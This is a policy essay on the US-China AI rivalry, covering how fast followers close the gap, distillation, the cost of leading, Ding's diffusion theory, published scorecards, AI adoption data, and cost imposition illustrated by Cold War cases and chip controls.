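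CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 at 800, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. The American model's odds were therefore about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 percent of the time. But if DeepSeek V4 already solves a task 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can do less than 3 percentage points better. Easy tests therefore make the gap look small, and a headline figure of 3 percent is a poor guide to the gap on hard problems.

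Measuring a lag by the age of the model that the follower has matched can also miss a jump that the leader has just made. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 on the same index.

For some purposes the follower's model is good enough, however far ahead the leader is. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Those attacks threaten users even if an American model could produce better ones.

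### How followers catch up

A follower benefits from knowing that something can be done. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

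Published research speeds up this kind of imitation, but companies now keep many details secret. Even a follower who learns the method has to experiment to make it work and then train a new model for perhaps three months, while the leader keeps improving. Some methods also help less if the follower has few chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient.

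Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. But they move in both directions, and the richest companies can outbid the rest. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Open weights save a follower the cost of building a model from scratch. But this mostly helps others catch up with China, because American companies publish their weaker models. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model that scored 141 on the ECI. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150. Large open models are also expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a single chip. The supply of open models could shrink too, as Alibaba has shown signs of preferring closed releases.

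Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics test. A smaller model trained on its answers scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent. Only about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, are enough to distill R1, and Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. Fast Company Middle East reported that Google has complained of someone prompting its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to copy the model's reasoning.

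Leaders can slow distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or by selling their best models only to selected customers. Even without these measures, a distilled model may do well on a few tests and badly elsewhere, and strong reasoning usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further, but less than ten times. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that distillation contributed little to Kimi K3 and credits the model to good work on data, algorithms and design, though only Moonshot, its developer, knows what data it used. If Interconnects is right, a crackdown on distillation will give the United States less time than supporters of the crackdown hope.

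Stealing a model's weights could eliminate the lag overnight, but there is little public evidence that this has happened. DW's coverage of Kimi K3 mentioned accusations of intellectual property theft, but these don't prove that anyone copied an American model's weights. A thief would have to get past the company's security and would need enough chips to run the model. A thief who couldn't improve the stolen model would also fall behind again. At the pace METR currently measures, the model's time horizon would be half the leader's in under four months and a quarter in about seven. Stealing the training method would have a more lasting effect, because the thief could use it to build new models.

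### What it costs to lead and to follow

Waiting makes a given capability much cheaper to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a user who waits seven months pays less than a quarter of the original price. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell far faster than average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

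These are the costs of running a model, and the leader's customers can get the savings too. CAISI compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap OpenAI model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 cost less on five of seven tests, and across all seven it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Falling prices also don't help a follower who lacks the chips to serve many users, and they apply only to abilities that someone has already developed.

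Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 appears to have roughly matched GPT-5 with much less training computation. It was released in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 scored 150, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10^24 operations, and its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 11 times as many. The comparison covers only the final training run and relies mostly on public tests.

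Kaplan's disclosure suggests that final training runs at the frontier may also be smaller than outsiders believed. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), so other developers may need more compute for the same result.

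Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and the leader pays for the ones that fail. A follower that knows what worked can skip many of these, but not all. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

The answer to Marshall's question therefore depends on the use. A health ministry that wants AI to read scans can wait seven months and save most of the cost, but seven months may be too long for an agency that has to find flaws in its own software before a rival does.

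### Whether following will stay cheap

People who expect followers to keep up can point to a lag that has stayed within a fairly narrow range since 2024, despite American spending. Moonshot competes with Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say the latest open models are more useful than earlier ones. They think nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. If algorithms matter more than the size of a training run, a few good ideas could let a poorer company catch up quickly.

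In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that copying, hiring and distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage. It thinks the Chinese companies' lag is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, partly because of export controls. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may be widening. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more reliable than open ones with similar scores, and that Chinese open-weight companies may soon have trouble raising money.

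A rough calculation shows how the length of a lead depends on compute, algorithms and distillation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If the leader's compute stays constant, a follower with a tenth as much that learns every new algorithm at once would reach the leader's present level in about 15 months, the time algorithms take to become ten times as efficient. If distillation makes the follower's compute three times as effective, the lag falls to about 8 months, close to what CAISI measured for DeepSeek. The match may be a coincidence, because the threefold figure is invented and the others are uncertain.

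Now suppose that AI-assisted research doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, to 36-fold a year. If new ideas still spread at once, the lag falls to 4 months. If the leader keeps each idea secret for six months, the lag is 10 months, slightly longer than before the speedup. But the follower would need 20 times its compute to match the leader's current model, compared with 3.3 times in the earlier case.

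AI-assisted research therefore helps the leader most when its ideas stay secret. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI described the benefits of such research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests that the benefits have grown. Followers can also use AI in their research, but with fewer chips and older models. If secrecy is working, followers' lag on private tests should lengthen over the next few generations of models.

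## Comparative advantage: where each country is strong and how AI spreads through its economy

A country that lets its rival pay for the most expensive AI research can spend the savings on putting AI to use. Whether that is wise depends on what each country does relatively well, and on whether national power comes more from having the best models or from using AI widely.

Economists say a country has a comparative advantage in the activity where it gives up least to produce more. Marshall used the term more loosely, for any area in which a country competes better or more cheaply than its rival.

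### Specializing without trade

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one unit of budget buys the United States either 10 units of frontier capability (better models) or 6 units of deployment (AI used in factories, offices and armed forces). The same budget buys China either 4 units of frontier capability or 5 of deployment. The United States is better at both, but it gives up only 0.6 units of deployment for each extra unit of frontier capability, while China gives up 1.25. The United States therefore has a comparative advantage in frontier capability, and China has one in deployment.

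Trading partners could both gain from this. If each country splits ten units of budget evenly, America gets 50 units of frontier capability and 30 of deployment, and China gets 20 and 25. Suppose instead that China puts its whole budget into deployment, while America puts seven units into the frontier and three into deployment. If America then sells 20 units of frontier capability for 18 of deployment, it ends up with 50 and 36, and China with 20 and 32. Both have more deployment than before and the same frontier capability.

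Rivals do not exchange their surpluses like this. If the two countries specialize and then refuse to trade, America has 70 units of frontier capability but only 18 of deployment, while China has 50 of deployment and no frontier capability. A rival therefore gains from specializing only if the area it chooses decides relative power.

If national power is a weighted average of the two areas, with weight w on the frontier, a unit of American budget adds 10w at the frontier or 6(1 − w) in deployment, so the frontier is the better choice when w is above 37.5 percent. A unit of Chinese budget adds 4w at the frontier or 5(1 − w) in deployment, so the frontier is the better choice for China only when w is above about 56 percent.

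| Weight of the frontier | America's best choice | China's best choice | American power | Chinese power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Deployment | Deployment | 48 | 40 |
| 50% | Frontier | Deployment | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | Frontier | Frontier | 80 | 32 |

Following comparative advantage is right for both countries only in the middle row. In the top row, if America stayed at the frontier, it would have 20 units of power against China's 40, despite being better at everything. America also does much better when the frontier matters most. This gives it a reason to move the competition to the frontier, as Marshall advised, but also to believe too readily that the competition is already there.

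A weighted average is a simplification, because a country without good models has little to deploy unless it can get someone else's. The two countries do exchange some AI without having agreed to. Chinese developers distill American models, and American companies use Chinese open-weight ones. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, said on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that companies had privately told him they were uncomfortable with Chinese models but would still run them for simpler work, at about 5 percent of the price.

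### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through its economy than on whether it dominates new, fast-growing industries. General-purpose technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries, and become more valuable in combination with other inventions.

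A general-purpose technology raises a country's productivity only after many industries have adapted it to their own work. That depends more on having many competent engineers and technicians than on having a few brilliant inventors. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce these engineers and technicians "skill infrastructure", and he expects the country with the broadest base of such skills to gain the most.

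Ding takes his evidence from past industrial revolutions. *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024), an essay adapted from the book, sides with economic historians who explain Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840 more by the spread of iron machinery through many trades than by its inventions in cotton textiles, which many accounts credit. Although Britain's rivals had better higher education for scientists and engineers, Britain had mechanics' institutes, which taught applied mechanics to ordinary workers, often in night lectures.

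The United States overtook Britain in productivity between about 1870 and 1914. It used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, although other countries made more sophisticated machines. By 1907 it had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany. Technical schools and standard screw threads helped. Germany led the world in chemistry, but American universities trained chemical engineers who carried basic processes into glassmaking, food processing and oil refining.

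Japan is his example of a failed rise. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, and productivity there boomed in the 1990s.

These gains can take a long time. In an interview in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding said that electricity did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo, because factories needed complementary inventions such as steam turbines.

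### Objections to the theory

Reviewers debated the book with Ding in a journal roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, objected that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance. If green energy turned out to matter more than AI, a country might need different institutions to spread it. He also thought following the theory would demand too much of politicians, who would have to act decades before the results appeared.

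Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, warned that Ding's argument could become circular. Ding does not specify in advance which training systems work, so a reader can end up calling a system effective because diffusion happened. Ding conceded this omission in the same roundtable and replied that the form of such institutions has changed, from night lectures to computer science degrees, while their function has stayed the same.

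The sharpest disagreement was over Japan. David Kang, of the University of Southern California, thought Japan never had much chance of catching up with the United States, because its population was far smaller. It also failed to reform its economy, which grew by less than 1 percent a year from 1990 to 2019. China has four times as many people as the United States, so he argued that it needs only a quarter of American output per person to catch up. Ding answered that power depends on efficiency as well as size, since a large population also uses up resources. He noted that Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now at about 65 percent.

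Ding is right that Japan was a serious challenger, but Kang's objection still weakens the argument. If a failure to reform could have stopped Japan's rise by itself, the case doesn't show that computers decided the outcome. The other cases also have competing explanations. High American wages, for instance, gave manufacturers a reason to buy machines regardless of what schools taught. The book's statistical test across many countries helps, but it links software skills to computer use, not to the rise of great powers.

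The theory is most convincing about economic strength over several decades. It is much less useful to a government that fears a war or a devastating cyberattack within three years.

### RAND's diffusion marathon

Ding applied the theory to American policy in *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, published by RAND on 30 September 2025. He thinks the United States is training for a sprint towards AGI when it should prepare for an "AI diffusion marathon", in which the two countries spread AI through their economies over decades. Most of the paper is a national strategy for diffusion.

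A strategy of this kind calls for a different measure of success from the leading start-ups, research spending and highly cited papers that officials usually count. Ding told the South China Morning Post that officials should ask which country can carry breakthroughs from its best laboratories to small and medium-sized businesses in Iowa or in Qinghai, an inland Chinese province. He thinks this depends mainly on people's skills.

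A year earlier, in *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding had called for more support for community colleges that train workers to use AI, and for full funding of the workforce programs in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research. He also wanted applied technology centers that test new methods for companies, and more field services like the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, whose specialists help smaller manufacturers adopt new technology. He thought visa denials and chip controls would fail to keep AI from China, because no country had monopolized a foundational technology in earlier industrial revolutions.

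Those measures are cheap compared with a large data center, and most would be useful even if AGI arrived soon. He has less reason to be confident about monopoly. If AI progress is fast, a government could benefit from delaying its rival by a year or two, even without gaining a monopoly.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named slow adoption as the main bottleneck. Ding compared the plan to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds out, because he thought the administration's other policies had done far more damage to the country's ability to spread AI.

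In a later RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) offers a different version of the marathon view. He argues that countries compete to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that spread AI fast but badly could therefore fall behind a slower and more careful one. By contrast, Ding's historical measures, such as horsepower per worker, count only how much of a technology people use.

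### Whether deployment is really China's strength

The two governments' choices look much like the middle row of the table. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the United States is betting that frontier capability will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and China that adoption and scale will matter more. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, calls China's leaders "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They take AI very seriously and, through a policy called "AI Plus", aim to bring it into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. According to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, a 2026 working paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire takes a similar view, describing China's strategy as "diffusion-forward", with AI treated as an input to factories, robotics and logistics.

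But a government can emphasize something that its country does badly. Ding, who cares most about deployment, has long thought it a Chinese weakness. In his 2023 testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he told the Senate intelligence committee that China was far from being a science and technology superpower when judged by its capacity to spread technology. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he cited regulatory obstacles and China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies.

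In his figures from 2024, China ranked 83rd on one index of access to information and communication technologies, 67 places behind the United States. China had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published in a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States. American firms had also been much quicker to adopt cloud computing and industrial software.

These figures measure conditions for spreading AI, not its actual spread, and they predate most of China's recent push. Cheap open-weight models may also reduce the need for local experts, since a factory can start from a working model instead of hiring someone to build one. But training engineers and reorganizing companies takes years, so a gap that large in 2024 probably hasn't disappeared. If Ding is still right, China is concentrating on an area where America is better. That can still be sensible under comparative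 advantage if China is even further behind at the frontier.

### Five races at once

Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND divide the contest more finely. According to Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the United States may lead narrowly in innovation, the race towards AGI, but it is in a weaker position in four others:

- **National security:** American agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy technology slowly. China's government requires civilian companies to help the military, which gives it a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into weapons.
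- **The economy:** American companies excel in software, while China installs more industrial robots than any other country and runs some factories around the clock without workers.
- **Global technology:** American firms invest mainly in wealthy countries. China offers subsidized infrastructure and "good enough" AI to many poorer ones in Africa, Asia and Latin America.
- **Safety:** In this race to the bottom, both countries are tempted to cut corners, and the aim is to avoid running it.

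Kahl and Mitre would protect the innovation lead with export controls and tighter laboratory security. They also propose developing military applications with AI companies, offering tax credits for AI in manufacturing, retraining displaced workers, providing government-backed finance for data infrastructure abroad, and cooperating narrowly with China on safety.

This list covers every race, and Kahl and Mitre don't say which one a government with limited money should neglect. In 1972, Marshall advised leading in fewer fields. Efforts in one race can also hinder another. Offering cheap AI to developing countries uses chips that American laboratories want for research, and sharing safety practices with China could reveal something about how American models work.

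### Two published scorecards

*Welcome to the Arena* (2025) compares the two countries in twelve areas of technology. It updates a similar analysis from 2022 and was published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. For each technology, SCSP judged who leads and which way the balance is moving, and gave its level of confidence in each judgment. It preferred to measure working capabilities and used indicators such as scientific publications only as indirect evidence.

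Advanced batteries are the best example of the format. SCSP judged with high confidence that China leads, because Chinese factories could make 1,705 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2023, compared with 93 for American factories. It had low confidence about how that lead would change, because the number of American battery plants had grown from two in 2019 to more than 34 in 2024, while China was using less than 40 percent of its capacity and might flood world markets.

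SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a less useful verdict, calling both the lead and the direction "contested", with moderate confidence. Private AI investment in the United States was almost nine times China's in 2023, but China had the most developers of large language models, and its open models were competing with good American ones. The summary of the full report nevertheless lists AI among the fields in which the United States "maintains leadership". SCSP noticed DeepSeek before the company's R1 model surprised Washington later in January 2025.

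JPMorganChase published its assessment in May 2026 for companies that have to plan around the rivalry. It covers policy, hardware, models and software, energy, finance, socioeconomics, and military and security uses. The ratings are its analysts' judgments, based on public data and other people's research. The analysts concluded that the United States has a meaningful overall lead, but that it is narrower and more fragile than most people think.

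| Area | Kahl and Mitre | JPMorganChase |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | Narrow American lead | American lead, but smaller than test scores suggest |
| Chips and data centers | American edge, partly due to export controls | Clearest American advantage, with 1.7 times China's data center capacity |
| Use in the economy | America ahead in software, China in factories | Unclear which country will adopt AI more successfully |
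| Military use | Structural advantage for China | No decisive shift, and both militaries struggle to adopt AI widely |
| Use in other countries | China gaining in poorer countries | Chinese open models gaining market share |

JPMorganChase also gives China the advantage in energy and the United States a large one in capital. Some of its reasoning is open to challenge. Its evidence that Chinese models are closing the gap comes from the CAISI evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. It also says that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse. But by the bank's own estimate, a Chinese maker of chipmaking machines won't threaten ASML, the Dutch leader, for at least a decade, so the American side also has an advantage that is hard to reverse.

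SCSP's report meets some of the standards of a net assessment. It can be compared with an earlier edition, and it states candidly how certain its judgments are. But its AI chapter relies mostly on figures for a single year, and the label "contested" gives a planner little to act on. The report also treats the twelve technologies separately, although some work together, as when batteries power drones that AI controls.

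JPMorganChase's report comes closer. It traces how one area affects another, such as how wide use of a model produces data for the next one. It notes that the two countries have different ideas of winning, and most of its chapters end with developments to watch, such as whether China can mass-produce advanced chips without the best machines. But many of its comparisons cover only a year or two.

Marshall thought that power had no meaning without a specific conflict, but neither scorecard specifies one, such as a war over Taiwan or a contest for export markets. The scorecards also don't weight their areas, so they show which country leads in each area but not which is ahead overall.

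### How widely each country uses AI

Estimates of AI use in the United States in 2026 depend on what is measured. A quarter of businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53 percent of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily.

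These numbers are compatible because the Census Bureau counts a two-person plumbing business and a national bank as one firm each, while Gallup counts workers, many of whom have large employers or use AI on their own initiative. Neither count measures how much anyone gains from AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, comes closer, with 37 percent of surveyed companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

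The best-known Chinese figure counts individuals. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. That total includes students and retired people who use a chatbot at home, so it can't be compared with either the Census figure or Gallup's. It is also more than a year older.

Industrial robots can be counted the same way in both countries. China installed about 295,000 in 2024 and the United States about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025*. But Chinese factories employ more than 100 million people and American ones about 13 million, so the two countries installed robots at a similar rate per factory worker. In addition, many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI.

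The amount of AI infrastructure a country has is a poor measure of how much it uses AI. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80 percent of China's data centers may be idle, partly because they lack advanced chips. The available figures therefore don't establish which country is ahead in deployment. Asking similar firms in both countries the same questions, including how often they use AI and for which tasks, would give a better comparison.

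### Could a capable model spread itself?

Ding's theory depends on the scarcity of people who can adapt a new technology. A sufficiently capable AI might do the adapting itself, which an electric motor could not. It could write the software that connects it to a company's records, redesign jobs and train the staff. A country with the best models would then need fewer engineers to put them to use, and the quality of its models would determine how widely AI spread through its economy. Wei and Solingen raised this possibility in the roundtable when they asked whether AI is unique because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread.

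How much this would help the leader depends on its lead time. Suppose that America starts to deploy a new kind of AI and China matches the model seven months later, about the average lag that Epoch AI measured. Suppose also that China then spreads it 20 percent faster, and that both countries proceed at a steady pace. With a lag of L months and a speed advantage of g, China draws level after

L × (1 + g) ÷ g = 7 × 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 42 months.

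If America takes 20 years or longer to spread the technology, as with electricity, China is ahead for most of that time and the seven-month lead hardly matters. If the AI spreads itself so well that America needs only two years, America finishes three months before China and would have to do something decisive with that brief advantage. Self-spreading AI would also shrink g, because a country's own skills would matter less, and with a smaller g China would catch up later.

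AI adoption has so far been slower than improvement in the models. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, has grown very quickly since March 2025, but use at work has risen only gradually. JPMorganChase thinks that reliable AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, depend less on the underlying model than on infrastructure, rules and trust. It also reports two Chinese rulings that employers cannot lay off workers because of AI. Better models would not remove such legal limits, and running them for a whole economy takes a great many chips.

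This evidence comes from models that still need substantial human help, and it may be a poor guide to models that don't. An early sign that AI can spread without that help would be rapid adoption by firms with few technical staff. The adoption gap between computing firms and other firms in the Census Bureau's figures would close quickly, without a matching rise in the number of people trained to install AI.

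## Cost imposition: making the rival spend more than you do

Besides building up its own AI, a country can try to make its rival's AI more expensive. Marshall raised a similar idea about strategic weapons in 1972, when he asked how the United States could steer Moscow into spending more on things that threatened America less. Defense analysts now call this cost imposition, meaning peacetime choices that burden a rival more than they burden the country making them.

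### The mechanism and its conditions

Kenneth Ekman, an Air Force colonel, was comparing two fighter programs at the Pentagon. One clearly offered more capability for the money, but a colleague defended the other because it would "impose costs" on an adversary. Ekman did not understand the argument and gave way. He later worked out a definition in *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (Ekman, 2014). A country makes a peacetime choice about which weapons to buy, where to base them or how to use them, and a rival responds. The choice imposes a cost if the response causes the rival more hardship than the choice caused the country that made it. The hardship is usually financial, but it can also be lost time or a shortage of engineers.

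Cost imposition depends on predicting how the rival will respond. A rival that ignores the move spends nothing, and one that finds a cheap way around it spends less than the side that made the move. The rival's spending also counts only if the move caused it, so a weapon it would have built anyway is not an imposed cost, however expensive the weapon is.

A cost-imposing strategy has to burden the rival more than the country using it, relative to each side's means, so equal spending hurts the poorer country more. It should also draw the rival's money away from something more dangerous. Rubles that Moscow spent on air defense over Soviet territory could not buy missiles aimed at Chicago. But a move that leads the rival to raise its whole military budget may impose a large cost and still leave both countries less safe.

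Ekman regarded cost imposition as the best case in military competition, but a rare one. More often, a country matches or counters its rival as efficiently as it can, or concedes an area and saves the money.

### What the histories leave out

Ekman complained that histories of cost imposition mostly record successes, count the costs incompletely, and leave it unclear whether anyone intended the result. Failures are hard to find because defense secretaries don't publicize them in annual reports to Congress, and because a historian who doesn't know what a government was trying to do can't tell a failed attempt from an ordinary purchase.

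Ekman's example is HMS Dreadnought, the battleship that Britain built in secret and launched in 1906. Some historians credit it with a victory over Germany, which halted its shipbuilding and redesigned the Kiel Canal to take larger ships. But Britain had the world's dominant navy, so it also had the most to lose when older battleships became obsolete. It retired 150 ships and paid up to 30 percent more for new ones than for the previous class. According to one assessment Ekman cites, the two countries devoted equivalent resources to modernizing their navies. Britain did gain an advantage at sea for at least 20 years, so Dreadnought may have been a good investment even if it did not burden Germany more than Britain.

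### Bombers, stealth aircraft and missile defense

The best-known Cold War case is the contest between American bombers and Soviet air defenses. By Ekman's count, the Soviets fielded more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of air-defense guns and at least 15 major types of aircraft. The missiles alone cost $120 billion, by one estimate. Ekman also added up the American costs, which he thought other writers had neglected. The bombers and their refueling tankers cost about $128 billion in 1987 dollars to buy, not counting crews, bases, operations or upgrades.

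Neither figure is complete. The Soviet one leaves out the radars, guns and interceptor aircraft. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, $120 billion was as heavy a burden for Moscow as $240 billion would have been for Washington. The burden on Moscow was probably heavier, but it is uncertain by how much. Ekman called the case a qualified success.

In January 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cited the costs that bombers imposed on the Soviet Union as part of the reason for buying them, which is some evidence that the United States intended to impose those costs. But the Air Force had received its last B-52 in 1962, so much of the bomber force already existed. Moscow would also have bought many of the defenses anyway. Loftus and Marshall had attributed the Soviet commitment to air defense to the German invasion of 1941 and the power of the air defense service. Ekman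 conceded that the service's influence might explain the spending regardless of what the Americans did.

A study from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), led by Krepinevich, makes a stronger claim for the B-1 bomber, that it forced Moscow to invest in air defense "at the expense of offensive capabilities". That would be the ideal result of cost imposition, but Soviet military spending exceeded American spending by 50 percent in the decade before the Competitive Strategies Initiative began in 1986, and Soviet forces gained a large numerical lead in many kinds of weapon. Even if air defense was taking money from offensive forces, those forces were still well funded. The defenses also harmed the United States, since Soviet missiles in North Vietnam shot down American aircraft.

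Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar, should have been an especially effective way to impose costs, because they reduced the value of radars and missiles that Moscow had already bought. An article in War on the Rocks describes the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, as part of an American effort to offset Soviet strengths, and treats that effort as partly a way to make adversaries spend more. But an aircraft can't provoke a response while it is secret. The Pentagon disclosed in 1980 that it was working on stealth, but did not acknowledge the F-117 until November 1988, three years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Stealth was mainly meant to get aircraft through Soviet defenses in a war. Ekman quotes a historian who wrote that there had been "no detailed case study" of the contest between bombers and air defenses, particularly one using Russian sources.

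Such sources do exist for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, the missile defense research program that Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983. Many Americans believe SDI confronted Moscow with a technological race that the Soviets could not afford. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, tested this belief against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defense industry.

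The Soviet leadership paid little attention to SDI's technology at first. A commission of scientists, military officers and industry representatives concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet defense industry was more enthusiastic, because SDI helped it argue for its own projects. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programs on missile defense and space weapons. Most of the projects in them were older ones that had been regrouped, although together they looked like a massive response. One program included almost every launcher and satellite then in development, as well as the Mir space station.

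Moscow soon turned to cheaper answers. In 1987 it approved plans to shorten the time that rising missiles were exposed, to spin them so that a laser could not heat one spot, and to attack American satellites. Engineers also studied a missile that would split into up to ten rockets early in flight. Most of this used proven technology, and much of it was never built. Podvig found no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response to it substantially increased the burden on the Soviet economy.

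The United States spent roughly $30 billion on SDI over ten years. If the extra Soviet spending was as small as Podvig thinks, the program cost Washington more than it cost Moscow. Reagan had presented it as a way to stop missiles, so the theory that he meant to exhaust the Soviet economy relies heavily on hindsight. Frank Carlucci, who succeeded Weinberger as defense secretary, wrote that the purpose of competitive strategies was "not to bankrupt the Soviet Union".

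Defenders of SDI can reply that the fear of future costs influenced Mikhail Gorbachev more than the money he spent. Ekman argued this, citing Gorbachev's admission that the Soviet Union could no longer afford to compete. Podvig's documents are evidence against this view, because shifting resources to civilian use did not become a prominent topic in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. One official's papers can't show everything that worried Gorbachev, but they are better evidence than the timing of the Soviet collapse.

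SDI also left Moscow with new weapons. One Soviet project was a warhead that would glide through the atmosphere to avoid missile defenses. The Soviets tested it twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to newer American defenses.

### When the burden builds something useful

These cases suggest calculating an imposed cost as what the rival spends, minus what it would have spent anyway and the value of whatever the spending leaves behind. The table uses invented numbers for two countries with equal resources. One spends 10 on a move, and the other spends 30 in response.

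| What happens to the rival's 30 | Net burden on the rival |
|---|---|
| All of it is extra and builds nothing useful | 30 |
| The rival would have spent 20 of it anyway | 10 |
| 20 of it builds an industry the rival wanted | 10 |
| 20 of it builds that industry, but only after ten years | 18 |
| It builds an industry worth 35 | −5 |

In the first row, the rival bears three times your burden. In the third, the apparent three-to-one ratio has become one to one, so the advantage is gone. In the last, the move has pushed the rival into a profitable investment it had been too cautious to make.

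The fourth row shows why the same policy can look much more successful to someone who expects a short contest than to someone who expects a long one. At a discount rate of 5 percent, an industry worth 20 in ten years is worth about 12 now, so the net burden is 18. Someone who expects the contest to end before then would ignore the industry and count the burden as 30.

The size of each economy also affects the result. China's economy is about 65 percent the size of America's, so a net burden of 10 is about as heavy for China as 15 would be for the United States.

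### Chip controls as a test

The stated purpose of Washington's chip controls was denial rather than cost imposition. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a notice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, gives their purpose as restricting exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, interpreted them as an attempt to strangle Chinese AI by cutting off its best chips. Denial is meant to leave a rival without chips, whereas cost imposition can succeed even if the rival gets them, as long as the price is ruinous. The controls can still impose costs as a side effect.

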